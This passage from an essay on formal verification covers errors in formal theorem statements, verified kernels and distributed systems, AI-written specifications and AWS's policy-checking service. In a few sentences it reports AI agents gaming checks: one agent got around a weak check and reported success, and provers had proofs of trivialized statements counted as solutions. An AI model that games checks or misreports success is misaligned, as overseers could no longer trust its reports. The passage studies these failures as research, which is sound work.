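A theorem of this kind can be valid but too weak, as an extreme example shows. Physicists have general axioms that any quantum field theory should satisfy. A theory of particles that never interact also satisfies them, and mathematicians have long known how to construct one. If a formal theorem were only that some theory satisfies the axioms, it would be true but irrelevant to the strong force. The statement must also include whatever makes the theory Yang–Mills, and a physicist has to decide what that is.

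Reading the names in the code doesn't establish what a theorem is about either. In *New Member* (2025), Washburn, who was new to Lean and worked outside academia, asked Lean users for feedback on a proof of the existence of Yang–Mills theory and the mass gap. The proof had 9,250 lines, no added axioms and no "sorry". The final theorem is that an object with the property is_pure_su3_ym exists. Lean, like Isabelle, doesn't check that such names match their definitions, so the theorem concerns Yang–Mills theory only if the definition behind the name does. Washburn based the work on his own framework, which makes this hard for others to judge.

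The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. A kernel cannot detect this, because a formal proof shows which lemmas it uses but need not record who had the ideas. Only someone who knows the literature can notice the missing credit.

While the committee worked, mathematicians objected that it was keeping the proof secret. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is valuable because the material can then appear with an account of what it establishes. But they concluded that they should not set such a policy by themselves, and on 25 November they released everything else they had from OpenAI, marked as unassessed. OpenAI's October announcement also covered quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks to the theory, and a grand unified theory. Five of the best-qualified people in the world had spent up to a month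 on one submission. Other people had begun sending the committee their own proofs, and it could not promise to review them all.

### How often formal statements are wrong

Most formal statements don't get readers as careful as the Yang–Mills theorem did. Several recent audits have examined such statements in the problem collections that AI developers use to test their theorem provers.

In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) reviewed miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 problems, mostly from competitions, and found that the formal and informal versions disagreed for more than half of them. They corrected over 300 Lean statements and found 16 problems that were unprovable as written, for example because of missing brackets. Many other statements were provable but too easy. Some covered only non-negative numbers when the problem was about all real numbers, and some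 included the answer that contestants were supposed to find.

*Ground False*, a 2026 audit, examined 367 statements from another collection, ProofNet. It found that 104 were false and another 100 were unfaithful without being false, for a combined error rate of 56%. Applied to six more collections, the same procedure gave error rates from 4.8% to 60%. *Ground False* attributes this range mainly to how carefully the curators had worked, which suggests that a good process can reduce the error rate by a factor of ten.

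*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes a wider and shallower search. Automatic checkers scanned about 10,000 problems in five collections and produced 4,833 warnings, and a machine could confirm 398 of them as real defects. Some come from Lean's arithmetic. In the natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 because there are no negative natural numbers. The rule a − b + b = a is therefore false, since 3 − 5 + 5 gives 5. Dividing by zero also gives 0. Someone who knows the mathematics but not these conventions can easily misread a statement.

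*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) includes 3,752 AI-written formalizations that people labelled by hand, and only 1,142 of them (30%) meant the same as the original. Current models are surely much better, but the audits of ProofNet and miniF2F show that even translations published by experts and used for years can be unreliable.

Actual mistranslations often involve an error in a single condition. The claim in one problem is that for any real number α there are infinitely many pairs of positive whole numbers p and q for which p/q is within 1/q² of α. The Lean version requires a pair p_n, q_n with this property for every n, but it doesn't require the pairs to differ. For α = 3, a prover can use p = 3 and q = 1 for every n. Voss (2025), who pointed this out in the Lean community's chat, also noticed that the original problem is false, because no positive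 fraction p/q is within 1/q² of α = −2.

A subtler case comes from a Lean project on the theory of machine learning, which Qiu and colleagues use as their main example. The theorem is about sequences of random gains, as in a series of fair bets. Before each round, the average gain has to be zero given everything the player knows so far. The player should learn the actual gain only after the round, but the formal version required the player to know it beforehand. If the gain is already known, its average given that knowledge is the gain itself, so the gain must be zero. The theorem therefore applied only to games in which nobody wins or loses. It looked useful, and a machine could have checked every line of its proof. A developer noticed the problem and fixed it by moving the condition by one step.

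AI systems do prove flawed versions of mathematical statements. One paper in OpenAI's collection is about a two-dimensional complex, roughly a shape built from triangles, but the accompanying Lean theorem doesn't require the complex to be two-dimensional. OpenAI acknowledges this in its notes on the formalization. Ospanov and colleagues measured the effect on a larger scale by having one AI translate the miniF2F problems and another prove the results. With the best pair of systems, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the original test problems. After people excluded proofs of greatly simplified versions, which made up more than a third of the accepted proofs, the figure fell to 49.2%.

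### Catching a wrong statement

The easiest way to test a formal statement is to try to disprove it. If a prover finds a counterexample to a statement that should be true, somebody has made a mistake, and no expert has to spend time establishing that. The test would immediately catch the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros, but it only catches false statements. In the ProofNet audit, even a perfect disprover would have found only 104 of the 204 unfaithful statements.

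Another approach is to derive consequences that people can judge more easily than the statement itself, as the Yang–Mills committee's stronger tests did. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland connected it to inequalities about whole numbers that others had shown to be equivalent to the hypothesis. These inequalities don't mention the zeta function's zeros, so they don't depend on reading Mathlib's definition correctly. If the formal statement had meant something else, the connection would probably have failed.

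Sometimes the proof of a theorem is itself evidence that the theorem was stated correctly. Buzzard considers Axiom's success in proving the classification of finite simple groups by far the strongest evidence that its statement is correct. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If Axiom's system had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This argument is persuasive, but it is less good at ruling out a faulty definition that lets too many groups onto the list, because the statement that every finite simple group is on it would still be provable.

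A popular way to test a formalization is to have one language model translate the Lean code back into words and another compare the result with the original, because this can be fully automated. Ospanov and colleagues compared such an automated judge with people. For one translation system, the judge accepted a formalization for 97.5% of the miniF2F test problems, and people accepted one for 62.7%. For a better system, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%.

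The number of attempts matters here. The translators had up to 128 tries at each problem. When they had only one, the automated judge was stricter than people, and accepted 58.6% of the better system's translations where people accepted 88.1%. A judge that is strict on a single attempt can still let almost anything through if the translator keeps trying. Suppose it wrongly accepts a bad translation 3% of the time. Over 128 independent attempts, the chance that at least one bad translation gets through is

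1 − 0.97^128 ≈ 98%.

A developer who lets an AI revise a world model until the checker approves it would be following the same procedure. It would take very little effort to count the failed attempts and to be suspicious of a statement that passed on the hundredth try.

These systems are from 2025. In November 2026, Qiu and colleagues tested newer models on 197 statements from 18 Lean projects. They gave each model the informal text, the Lean statement and the definitions behind it, and asked whether the informal and Lean versions agreed. The two versions disagreed in 110 cases, most often because a condition was missing or altered. They had searched the projects' histories for suspicious changes, so this result does not estimate how often Lean projects go wrong.

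GPT-6.1 Sol did best, with 82.7% of its answers correct. Its results depended a lot on the instructions. A short prompt simply asked for a verdict, and a longer one asked for a structured comparison of the two versions. The reported rates correspond to these counts:

| Prompt | Wrong statements caught | Correct statements flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 89 of 110 | 12 of 86 |
| Structured comparison | 101 of 109 | 39 of 85 |

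Some rows fall short of 197 because the model occasionally gave no usable answer.

The longer prompt misses far fewer errors, as a safety case requires, but it also flags nearly half of the correct statements, and someone has to check each one. In a world model with 1,000 formal statements, of which 10 are wrong, it would catch about 9 of the errors and raise about 450 false alarms. The short prompt would catch about 8 and raise about 140. If experts read only the flagged statements, AI review would reduce their reading by roughly half with the longer prompt and by about 85% with the short one, but they would miss one or two errors. These numbers assume that the errors are as easy to find as those in the benchmark.

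The explanations were less reliable than the verdicts. GPT-6.1 Sol caught 101 errors with the longer prompt, and another AI judged that 92 of its explanations agreed with the reference. In a cryptographic example, the model correctly rejected a statement but gave the wrong reason. It also declared the real discrepancy harmless, based on a false claim about algebra. An engineer who followed that explanation would have repaired the wrong part and left the error in place.

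GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, proposed most of the reference answers, and a person decided the cases where its answer was uncertain. The scores therefore partly measure whether two related models agree, and an error that both miss would count as a correct answer.

Expert reading is still the standard by which people judge the other tests, but there is surprisingly little data on how well it works. Qiu and colleagues did not have mathematicians take the same test. *Ground False* describes judgements of faithfulness as subjective and without a collective consensus, and the people who compiled the published collections missed many errors. Another option is to compare translations made independently by several people. The strongest cases combine methods. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, had a statement that experts had argued over for years, an automatic comparison with that statement,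 and consequences that number theorists could recognize.

### Why a physical model is harder to check

Mathematicians can rely on definitions that nearly everyone in their field accepts, but physicists often can't. A lecture, *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), jokes about this using `sorry`, Lean's word for a gap: "Define a quantum field theory: sorry, we do not have that definition yet." Parts of geometry have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports that a language model settled nine open conjectures, with certificates in Lean. It also lists objects that Mathlib does not define, such as mean-curvature flow, a way surfaces change shape over time. A formalizer who needs one of these has to build the definition first and has no established version to compare it with.

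Another advantage of Mathlib's definitions is that thousands of theorems use them. If the library's definition of a prime number were wrong, proofs all over number theory would break. Perhaps a few dozen claims rest on a model of one company's supply chain, most of them from the same team, so an error in the model has far fewer chances to cause a visible failure.

Experts also usually know whether a theorem ought to be true. Everybody was convinced of Fermat's Last Theorem long before anyone formalized it, so a counterexample would have pointed to a mistake in the formal statement. But nobody knows in advance whether 60% immunity will stop a new disease. If a verifier refutes that claim, either the model or the vaccination plan may be wrong, and if it proves the claim, people are inclined to believe both the model and the plan. Trying to prove the opposite would not expose the formalizer's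 mistake of typing an infectious period of 7 days, because the claim is true in that model.

A physical model can express exactly what the expert meant and still be false. Fukui makes a similar point about medicine and the social sciences, where correctness depends on data and measurement as well as on the argument. The Yang–Mills committee didn't have to check whether gluons behave as the theory says, because physicists had spent decades testing that with particle accelerators. It only had to establish that the object in the Lean files was the one physicists had in mind. The SIR equations would pass the same kind of check, since they describe what the epidemiologist had in mind, but if the disease has a latent stage, the vaccination target would still be far too low.

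## Verified software and the assumptions outside the proof

Unlike a theorem, a program has to run on real hardware and do what its users wanted. Researchers have been proving programs correct for decades, and others have tried to break the verified programs. The results of both show where errors remain after a correct proof and how much expert work the proof took. This field is also relevant because ARIA has moved its programme into it.

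### The seL4 kernel

The kernel of an operating system controls the memory and processor for every other program, so one mistake in it can undermine all of them. seL4 is a deliberately small kernel. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report using Isabelle to prove that its C code always behaves as an abstract specification allows. They described the kernel at three levels of detail: an abstract specification of what each system call does, an executable design, and the C code. They then proved that the design does only what the specification permits, and that the C code does only what the design permits.

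| Part | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | About 4 person-months |
| Design and prototype | 5,700 lines of Haskell | About 2 person-years |
| Final program | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | About 2 person-months for the C |
| Proof | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | About 20 person-years, 9 of them on general tools and libraries |

The seL4 project took about 25 person-years in total, including documentation, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it. The abstract specification accounts for 1.3% of that. If an AI had done all the rest instantly, the project would have been at most 75 times faster, by Amdahl's law. If humans had also done the design and prototype, the human share would have been about 9% and the limit about 11 times.

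Even the lower figure is probably optimistic, because the experts were still revising the specification and design after they started the proof. The first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable design. Roughly half of these changes fixed bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. The proof also exposed many ordinary mistakes in the C code. Early users and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects, and verification uncovered another 144.

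Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their proof shows that the kernel has exactly the same bugs as its specification. They answer that the specification is a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation, and that it uses simpler concepts.

The project also publishes its assumptions, in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The original proof relied on the compiler, but on some processors an automatic tool now checks the compiled program against the C code. The main remaining assumptions are:

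- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The assembly code is correct, including the parts that manage the processor's caches.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code put the kernel into the right starting state.
- No other device overwrites the kernel by accessing memory directly.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel.

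The developers know the last assumption is false, because the proof does not cover timing and an attacker may learn something from how long an operation takes. They also had to work out by hand which conditions make the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally. Isabelle checked the conditions they listed but could not check whether the list was complete.

### Six weeks with the source code

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) put seL4 and other verified software into vehicles and paid a red team of professional hackers to attack them. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that the red team first attacked the unmodified vehicles and could take control of a quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rebuilt much of the quadcopter's software. They proved that the new software had no memory errors of the kind hackers exploit and ignored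 every message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The red team got all the source code and design documents and another six weeks, but could not break in.

In the next, harder test, the quadcopter's mission computer now ran seL4 with two partitions, one for the critical software and one for an ordinary Linux system with a camera application. The red team received full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. It destroyed the camera application during a flight but could not get out of the partition or disrupt the flying. Boeing's unmanned helicopter passed the same security test.

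A red team attacks the real machine, so it can expose a false assumption that a verifier would accept. But it tests only the attacks its rules allow. HACMS excluded hardware attacks and attacks that needed physical access, and the proofs did not guarantee that messages would get through if somebody jammed the radio. The theorems were also about security, so a quadcopter that obeyed a foolish order from its legitimate operator would have satisfied them.

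### Sixteen bugs around the proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They read the code and specifications, and they ran the systems while a tool duplicated or reordered network messages and made disk operations fail. They also checked whether a bug in one system occurred in the others. After more than eight months they had found 16 bugs:

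| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A server assumed that each request arrives in one piece, and crashed when one didn't |
| Specifications | 2 | An assertion repeated the condition just tested, so it was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
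| The proved protocols | 0 | |

The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is impressive because these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, with at least one in each.

The other specification bug was in IronFleet, which lets several servers act as one. Suppose a client sends IronFleet a request to add 1 to a counter. The servers do so, but their reply gets lost, so the client resends the request. The servers should detect the repeat and leave the counter alone. IronFleet's code did this correctly, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the check for repeats, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a single request to take the counter to any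 value.

IronFleet's developers disagreed that this was a bug. They had proved a property called *linearizability*, which they understood not to require executing each request exactly once, and they thought the application could handle repeats. They added a comment to the code saying so. Their theorem was correct, but a programmer who understood the term differently would have relied on a guarantee that didn't exist.

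Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified component fails only if the program has an error and the specification or the verifier has a matching one. IronFleet's specification was incomplete, but this did no harm because the program was correct. This protection is strongest when people write the program and the specification separately, and it weakens if one AI writes both.

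### Programs that AI has proved

Proving was about four fifths of the work on seL4, and AI agents can now do most of the proving. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes many Claude agents working in parallel to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel. The result has 1.6 million lines, eight times as many as the original seL4 proof.

In another project, ten agents built and verified lean-zip, a compression program in Lean. Its main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, then let the agent test it with more than 105 million inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code.

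Two bugs lay outside the proof. The first was in the part that unpacks archives, which had no theorems. Given a 156-byte file whose stated content size was several exabytes, the program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The second was in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program needs to run. The runtime adds 24 bytes to the size a program requests. For a request of 2^64 − 1 bytes, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes but allowed the program to write far more. People had trusted this code for years because every proof about a running Lean program assumes it is correct.

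*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of AI agents that wrote and verified security software, describes a subtler failure. One program calculates the encryption keys for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The agent swapped two of the inputs to the calculation, and the program still passed every proof. Two computers with the same mistake could presumably have communicated with each other. The error appeared only when the program connected to OpenSSH, a standard implementation, and the first encrypted message failed. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

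In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented an invalid proof, short enough to fit in a screenshot, that Lean marked as checked because of a bug. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

### Specifications that are too weak, empty or wrong

When AI also writes the specification, it makes the same kinds of mistakes that occur in theorem statements. The most important part of a program's specification is usually the *postcondition*, a statement of what must be true of the result. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the postcondition would require that the result is in the list and that no element is larger.

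Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced a 2025 system in which a language model writes programs in the verification language Dafny. With Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of simple tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny had shown that they would finish without certain errors, but not that their answers were right. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report such results, since the system's instructions never asked for postconditions.

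Their own system rejects programs that lack a postcondition referring to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. In their example, a program that returns 0 as the largest number in the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification if the specification requires only that the result isn't negative.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave language models 903 faulty C programs and descriptions of what each program should do, without mentioning that the programs were faulty. A faithful specification should make verification fail, so a pass suggests that the specification does not match the description.

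| Specification | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, and exposes the bug | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Fails the program but misstates the requirement | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Passes the program because it copies the bug | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Passes the program because it is too weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Could not be classified | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Not valid in the specification language | 176 | 413 | 390 |

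Only about a quarter of the attempts were clearly faithful. GPT-5.5 may have done better than this suggests, because many of its specifications were too complex for the automatic classification. Wang and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning, and newer models exist. For safety, the most worrying cases are the faulty programs that passed: 33 for GPT-5.5, 83 for GPT-5.4-mini and 69 for DeepSeek. For all three models, this happened more often because the specification copied the program's bug than because it was too weak to rule the bug out. A specification that copies the bug is no longer an independent check on the program.

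A developer who keeps whichever specification passes verification may discard the more useful one. One correct program in the same study counts the cells of a growing diamond shape with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the specification, and the verifier accepted it immediately. Given the description as well, it defined the shape step by step, as the description did, and the verifier could not complete the proof. The second specification is more useful because it could have exposed a wrong formula.

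Low scores for AI-written specifications can also reflect weak proving. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2025 and earlier on 164 small tasks, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28%. But a specification counted only if a language model could prove that it accepted the correct answers. For specifications written by experts, the best model could prove this only 30% of the time. The 28% is therefore weak evidence of how many of the AI's specifications were wrong.

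### Asking the person who knows

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the *intent gap*. Removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. Only the user knows which, so Lahiri considers validating specifications the central bottleneck and proposes two tests. A specification is *sound* if it accepts correct results and *complete* if it rejects incorrect ones. Developers can estimate both before anyone writes the program by checking whether the specification accepts known answers for sample inputs and rejects altered ones.

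These tests can catch flaws that experts miss. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists, without repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", yet a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. It should also have required the result to include every shared element.

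TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, generates several programs from one request, looks for an input on which their outputs differ, and prompts the user to say whether a particular output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the method makes good use of experts' time because its questions cover only differences that affect the result. A similar question could also settle what the epidemiologist meant by "10 days".

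### How much a person has to read

*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) estimates that reading specifications instead of code could cut human review by more than 90%. It plans to test this by comparing the number of lines in the specification with the number in the program and proof combined. By that measure, the reduction for seL4 would be nearly 98%. But nobody has to read the proof, because Isabelle checks it. Someone who reads seL4's specification instead of its C code reads 4,900 lines instead of 8,700, a reduction of 44%.

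Reading seL4's specification at 50 lines an hour takes about 98 hours. At the same ratio of specification to code, a million-line C program would need about 563,000 lines of specification, which would take more than six years to read full-time. People can therefore review the specifications of large systems only if specifications grow more slowly than code.

Whether a specification grows with the system depends on what the system does. Fisher and colleagues contrast seL4, a verified kernel, with CompCert, a verified compiler. A compiler is correct if its output behaves as the source program does, and that requirement stays the same when developers add another stage. A kernel has many separate behaviours, so a new system call usually requires more specification. World models are probably more like kernels, because each new component of a grid or supply chain behaves in its own way.

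People can read less if they check only the top-level claims of a proof. In the xv6 project, they still have to read the final theorem and the definitions it uses, but they don't have to trust most specifications of individual functions, because the proof assistant, Rocq, rejects the theorem if those specifications don't fit together. Lahiri reports that one well-chosen *invariant* for a whole module can replace hundreds of specifications for its functions. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of online banking, a single rule about the conservation of money stayed the same while the code grew substantially.

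Short specifications are easier to read but tend to rule out fewer incorrect programs. A specification that requires only that money be conserved would allow a bank to send it to the wrong account. The main theorem of lean-zip, taken by itself, would hold for a program that copied every file without compressing it. The requirements that cover the most code are also hard for AI to prove. *Vero* (2026), a test of agents on larger Lean projects, found that the unsolved cases were concentrated on properties involving several modules and on specialized mathematics.

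Sometimes the specification is longer than the program. One task used by Yang and colleagues is to sort every third element of a list and leave the others in place. A programmer can do this in about three lines of Python, while the formal specification takes 14. Reading the specification instead of the program saves no time, so it is useful only as a second, independent description that could conflict with the program. If an AI derives the specification from the program, it loses that use too because it is no longer independent.

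In the most extreme case, the specification replaces the program. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which AI turns the written standard for a network format into a formal description, and a verified tool turns this description into working code. Reviewers have no separately written program to compare with the description, so they have to check all of it. A world model is similar, because its readers can't skip most of it the way they can skip a proof.

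### Reusing and testing specifications

The best reply to these numbers is that people can reuse specifications across programs. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) verify cryptographic programs against existing libraries of specifications. Yang and colleagues needed several person-weeks of expert work for their 164 specifications, or about an hour each if the total was four weeks. An hour is a long time to spend on a three-line function, but very little for a definition that thousands of programs share.

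Sharing also spreads mistakes. Symbolic Software (2026) reported a wrong rounding constant in the formal specification of libcrux, a verified cryptography library. The company is in a public dispute with the library's makers, so its account may not be neutral. Still, the makers had verified the code against that specification, so further proof would not have corrected the constant.

Developers can test specifications much as they test programs. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables parts of a program at random and checks whether it still verifies. It rediscovered the problem with IronFleet's repeated requests after an average of 18 to about 8,000 attempts, depending on which part of the code it targeted. Developers can also write specifications that a computer can run. In *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (2026), an AI agent wrote such specifications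 for pKVM, the software that isolates virtual machines on Android, and found four substantial, previously unknown bugs.

Running test cases on a specification is also more reliable than asking a language model whether it is correct. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 191 of its own specifications that test cases had shown to be wrong, and approved 49 of them. Independent reviewers can also help if they look for counterexamples. In the project described in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), such reviews found errors that the agents' own tests had missed, including defects in published standards. But no human read the project's trusted parsers, which translate input files for the verified checkers.

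All of these tests need a source of right answers. OpenSSH supplied them for the SSH keys, and anybody could work them out by hand for the list of common elements. Testers can rerun a program as often as they like, including on inputs that no user has tried. An epidemiologist can compare a model with past outbreaks but cannot rerun the current one.

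## Company rules translated into logic

Company policies are well suited to dividing formalization between people and machines because a company can ask whoever wrote a policy what it means, whereas an epidemiologist studying a new disease has nobody to ask for the right answer. Amazon's cloud computing arm, AWS, already sells a service that divides the work this way. It released the service, Automated Reasoning checks, in August 2025 with the announcement *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy*. The service is for companies whose chatbots answer questions about things like leave, refunds or mortgages. A language model turns the written policy into logical rules, and staff who know the policy review and test them. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements, then checks the chatbot's answers against the rules.

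### From a handbook to a checked answer

The documentation uses parental leave as its running example. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends source sentences as clear as one that grants leave to full-time employees "with at least 12 months of continuous service". To formalize such a sentence, the language model first has to choose variables. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses these:

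| Variable | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| isFullTime | True or false | Whether the employee works full-time |
| tenureMonths | Whole number | Complete months of continuous employment |
| eligibleForParentalLeave | True or false | Whether the employee can take parental leave |

The rule that connects them is

(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)

The notation puts each operator before its arguments. In words, a full-time employee with more than 12 months of tenure is eligible.

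Suppose an employee who has worked full-time for 18 months asks whether they can take parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. Language models translate the exchange into two premises, isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and one claim, eligibleForParentalLeave = true. The solver looks for a situation in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. There isn't one, so the result is VALID. The result would be INVALID if the claim could not be true, and SATISFIABLE if it could be either true or false. If the premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other, the result is IMPOSSIBLE.

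This rule doesn't logically exclude part-time employees, although most handbook readers would assume it does. If a part-time employee asks about leave and the chatbot says no, this rule alone gives SATISFIABLE, because the company could still give part-time staff leave. Somebody has to write a second rule that excludes them.

A VALID result also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says a fake doctor's note allows late homework. The claim might pass if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The missing variable is a structural error, like the missing latent stage in the epidemic model. However, the service will probably list the fake note among the parts of the text it couldn't translate.

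### Twelve months or thirteen

The recommended sentence grants leave after *at least* 12 months, while the rule requires *more than* 12. The sentence and the rule come from different pages of the documentation, but the same mismatch appears within a single example in AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, where the source document requires "12+ months" and the corrected rule still has `tenureMonths > 12`. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* contains the same mismatch.

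The error is larger than it looks, because tenureMonths counts complete months and so first exceeds 12 when it reaches 13. For somebody who starts work on 1 March 2025, the possible versions give these dates:

| Version | First day of entitlement |
|---|---|
| "At least 12 months" | 1 March 2026 |
| "More than 12 months" | 2 March 2026 |
| tenureMonths > 12, in complete months | 1 April 2026 |

The formal rule is wrong under either reading of the English. A reviewer could easily miss this, since the rule looks like a literal translation of "more than 12 months" and the error shows only when the rule is read alongside the variable's description. Changing > to ≥ would give the first reading, while the second needs a variable that counts days.

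If an employee with exactly 12 months of tenure asks about leave and the chatbot correctly says yes, the result is SATISFIABLE. Adding a rule that the troubleshooting page suggests elsewhere, which denies leave when tenureMonths is 12 or less, changes the result to INVALID, though the solver has made no mistake in either case.

The language model makes this choice first, and the staff can correct it if they notice. The documentation's example tests use tenures such as 3, 18 and 24 months, for which all three versions give the same result. But AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* advises testing boundary conditions, and a test with exactly 12 months would expose the error. The service can also generate situations that the rules allow, which staff mark as realistic or not. They would probably object if they saw a full-time employee with 12 months' tenure and no entitlement.

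Real policies contain harder choices. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) first described the research behind the product in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. For a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues formalized Ryanair's refund policy. It was unclear whether a death on the day of travel counts the same as one before it. The policy also offers a possible refund for delays of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it. The airline has to settle these questions because the text doesn't.

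Even the paper's demonstration of what the solver can do depends on an ambiguity. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says the money isn't enough. With the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and tax, admission costs $35.75. Two Claude models gave the same answer as the chatbot. The solver found that the senior could pay $35.34 by accepting a smaller discount in order to use credits that cost 60 cents each and count as a dollar.

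But this total depends on applying the 10% tax on the "final expense" to the $32.13 the visitor spends. If the tax applies to the $38.13 admission fee instead, the total is $35.94, and the chatbot was right.

### Comparing several translations

Language models can also make mistakes when they translate the question and answer, so the service has several models do it independently. It can't just compare the text of their translations, because different formulas can mean the same thing. For whole numbers, tenureMonths > 12 and tenureMonths ≥ 13 are equivalent. A solver checks whether two formulas are equivalent by searching for a value that makes one true and the other false. For tenureMonths > 12 and tenureMonths ≥ 12, it would find 12.

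An and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Three language models each translate the question and answer into premises and claims.
2. For each pair of a premise P and a claim C, the solver counts the translations that imply "if P, then C". It excludes any translation that contradicts P, since that would imply "if P, then C" for every C.
3. The share of translations that pass is the pair's confidence score.
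4. By default, the service gives a verdict only if all three pass. Otherwise it reports an ambiguity and shows two competing translations, with a situation in which they differ.

Comparing the three models' translations works well against random slips. If each model independently mistranslates 5% of sentences, and there are ten equally likely ways to get a sentence wrong, all three make the same mistake about once in 800,000 sentences. If one model turns "2 years" into tenureMonths = 2 and the others write 24, the disagreement is obvious.

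But agreement between models can't reveal a misreading they all share. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* mentions a variable called timelyReportingNotFeasible. To express that timely reporting was feasible, a model has to negate a name that already contains a negation, and models often drop one of the two. If three models all drop the same one, the confidence score is perfect even though the translation is wrong.

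*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) shows that translations can differ in detail and still share a flaw. It reproduces four formalizations of a question that evidently asks whether more people are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. One gives Genghis Khan at least 1,000,000 relatives and Julius Caesar at most 500,000, while another gives them 16 and 1. All four assume that Genghis Khan's number is larger, which is what the question asks.

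A more basic gap in Amazon's procedure is that it compares translations of the question and answer but not of the policy, which a language model translates once and reuses. If a rule in the policy is mistranslated, three correct translations of "I have worked here for 12 months" will all be checked against that faulty rule, and the service will still report full confidence in its translation of the sentence.

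Comparing translations of the rules would also make sense. Several models could each formalize the sentence about leave, and the solver could turn any difference into a question for the personnel department, such as whether someone with exactly 12 months is eligible. The company would pay for this once per policy instead of once per chatbot answer.

Other checks depend less on agreement between language models. One is round-trip translation, which *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett) tested on Texas statutes. In another, a program works out a sentence's possible readings by linguistic analysis. *FOL-Proof* (2026) does this and certifies a formula if it is logically equivalent to at least one reading. This could catch a mistake that three language models share, but it doesn't show which reading the company meant, so both interpretations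 of Ryanair's five-hour rule could pass.

### What Amazon's 99% measures

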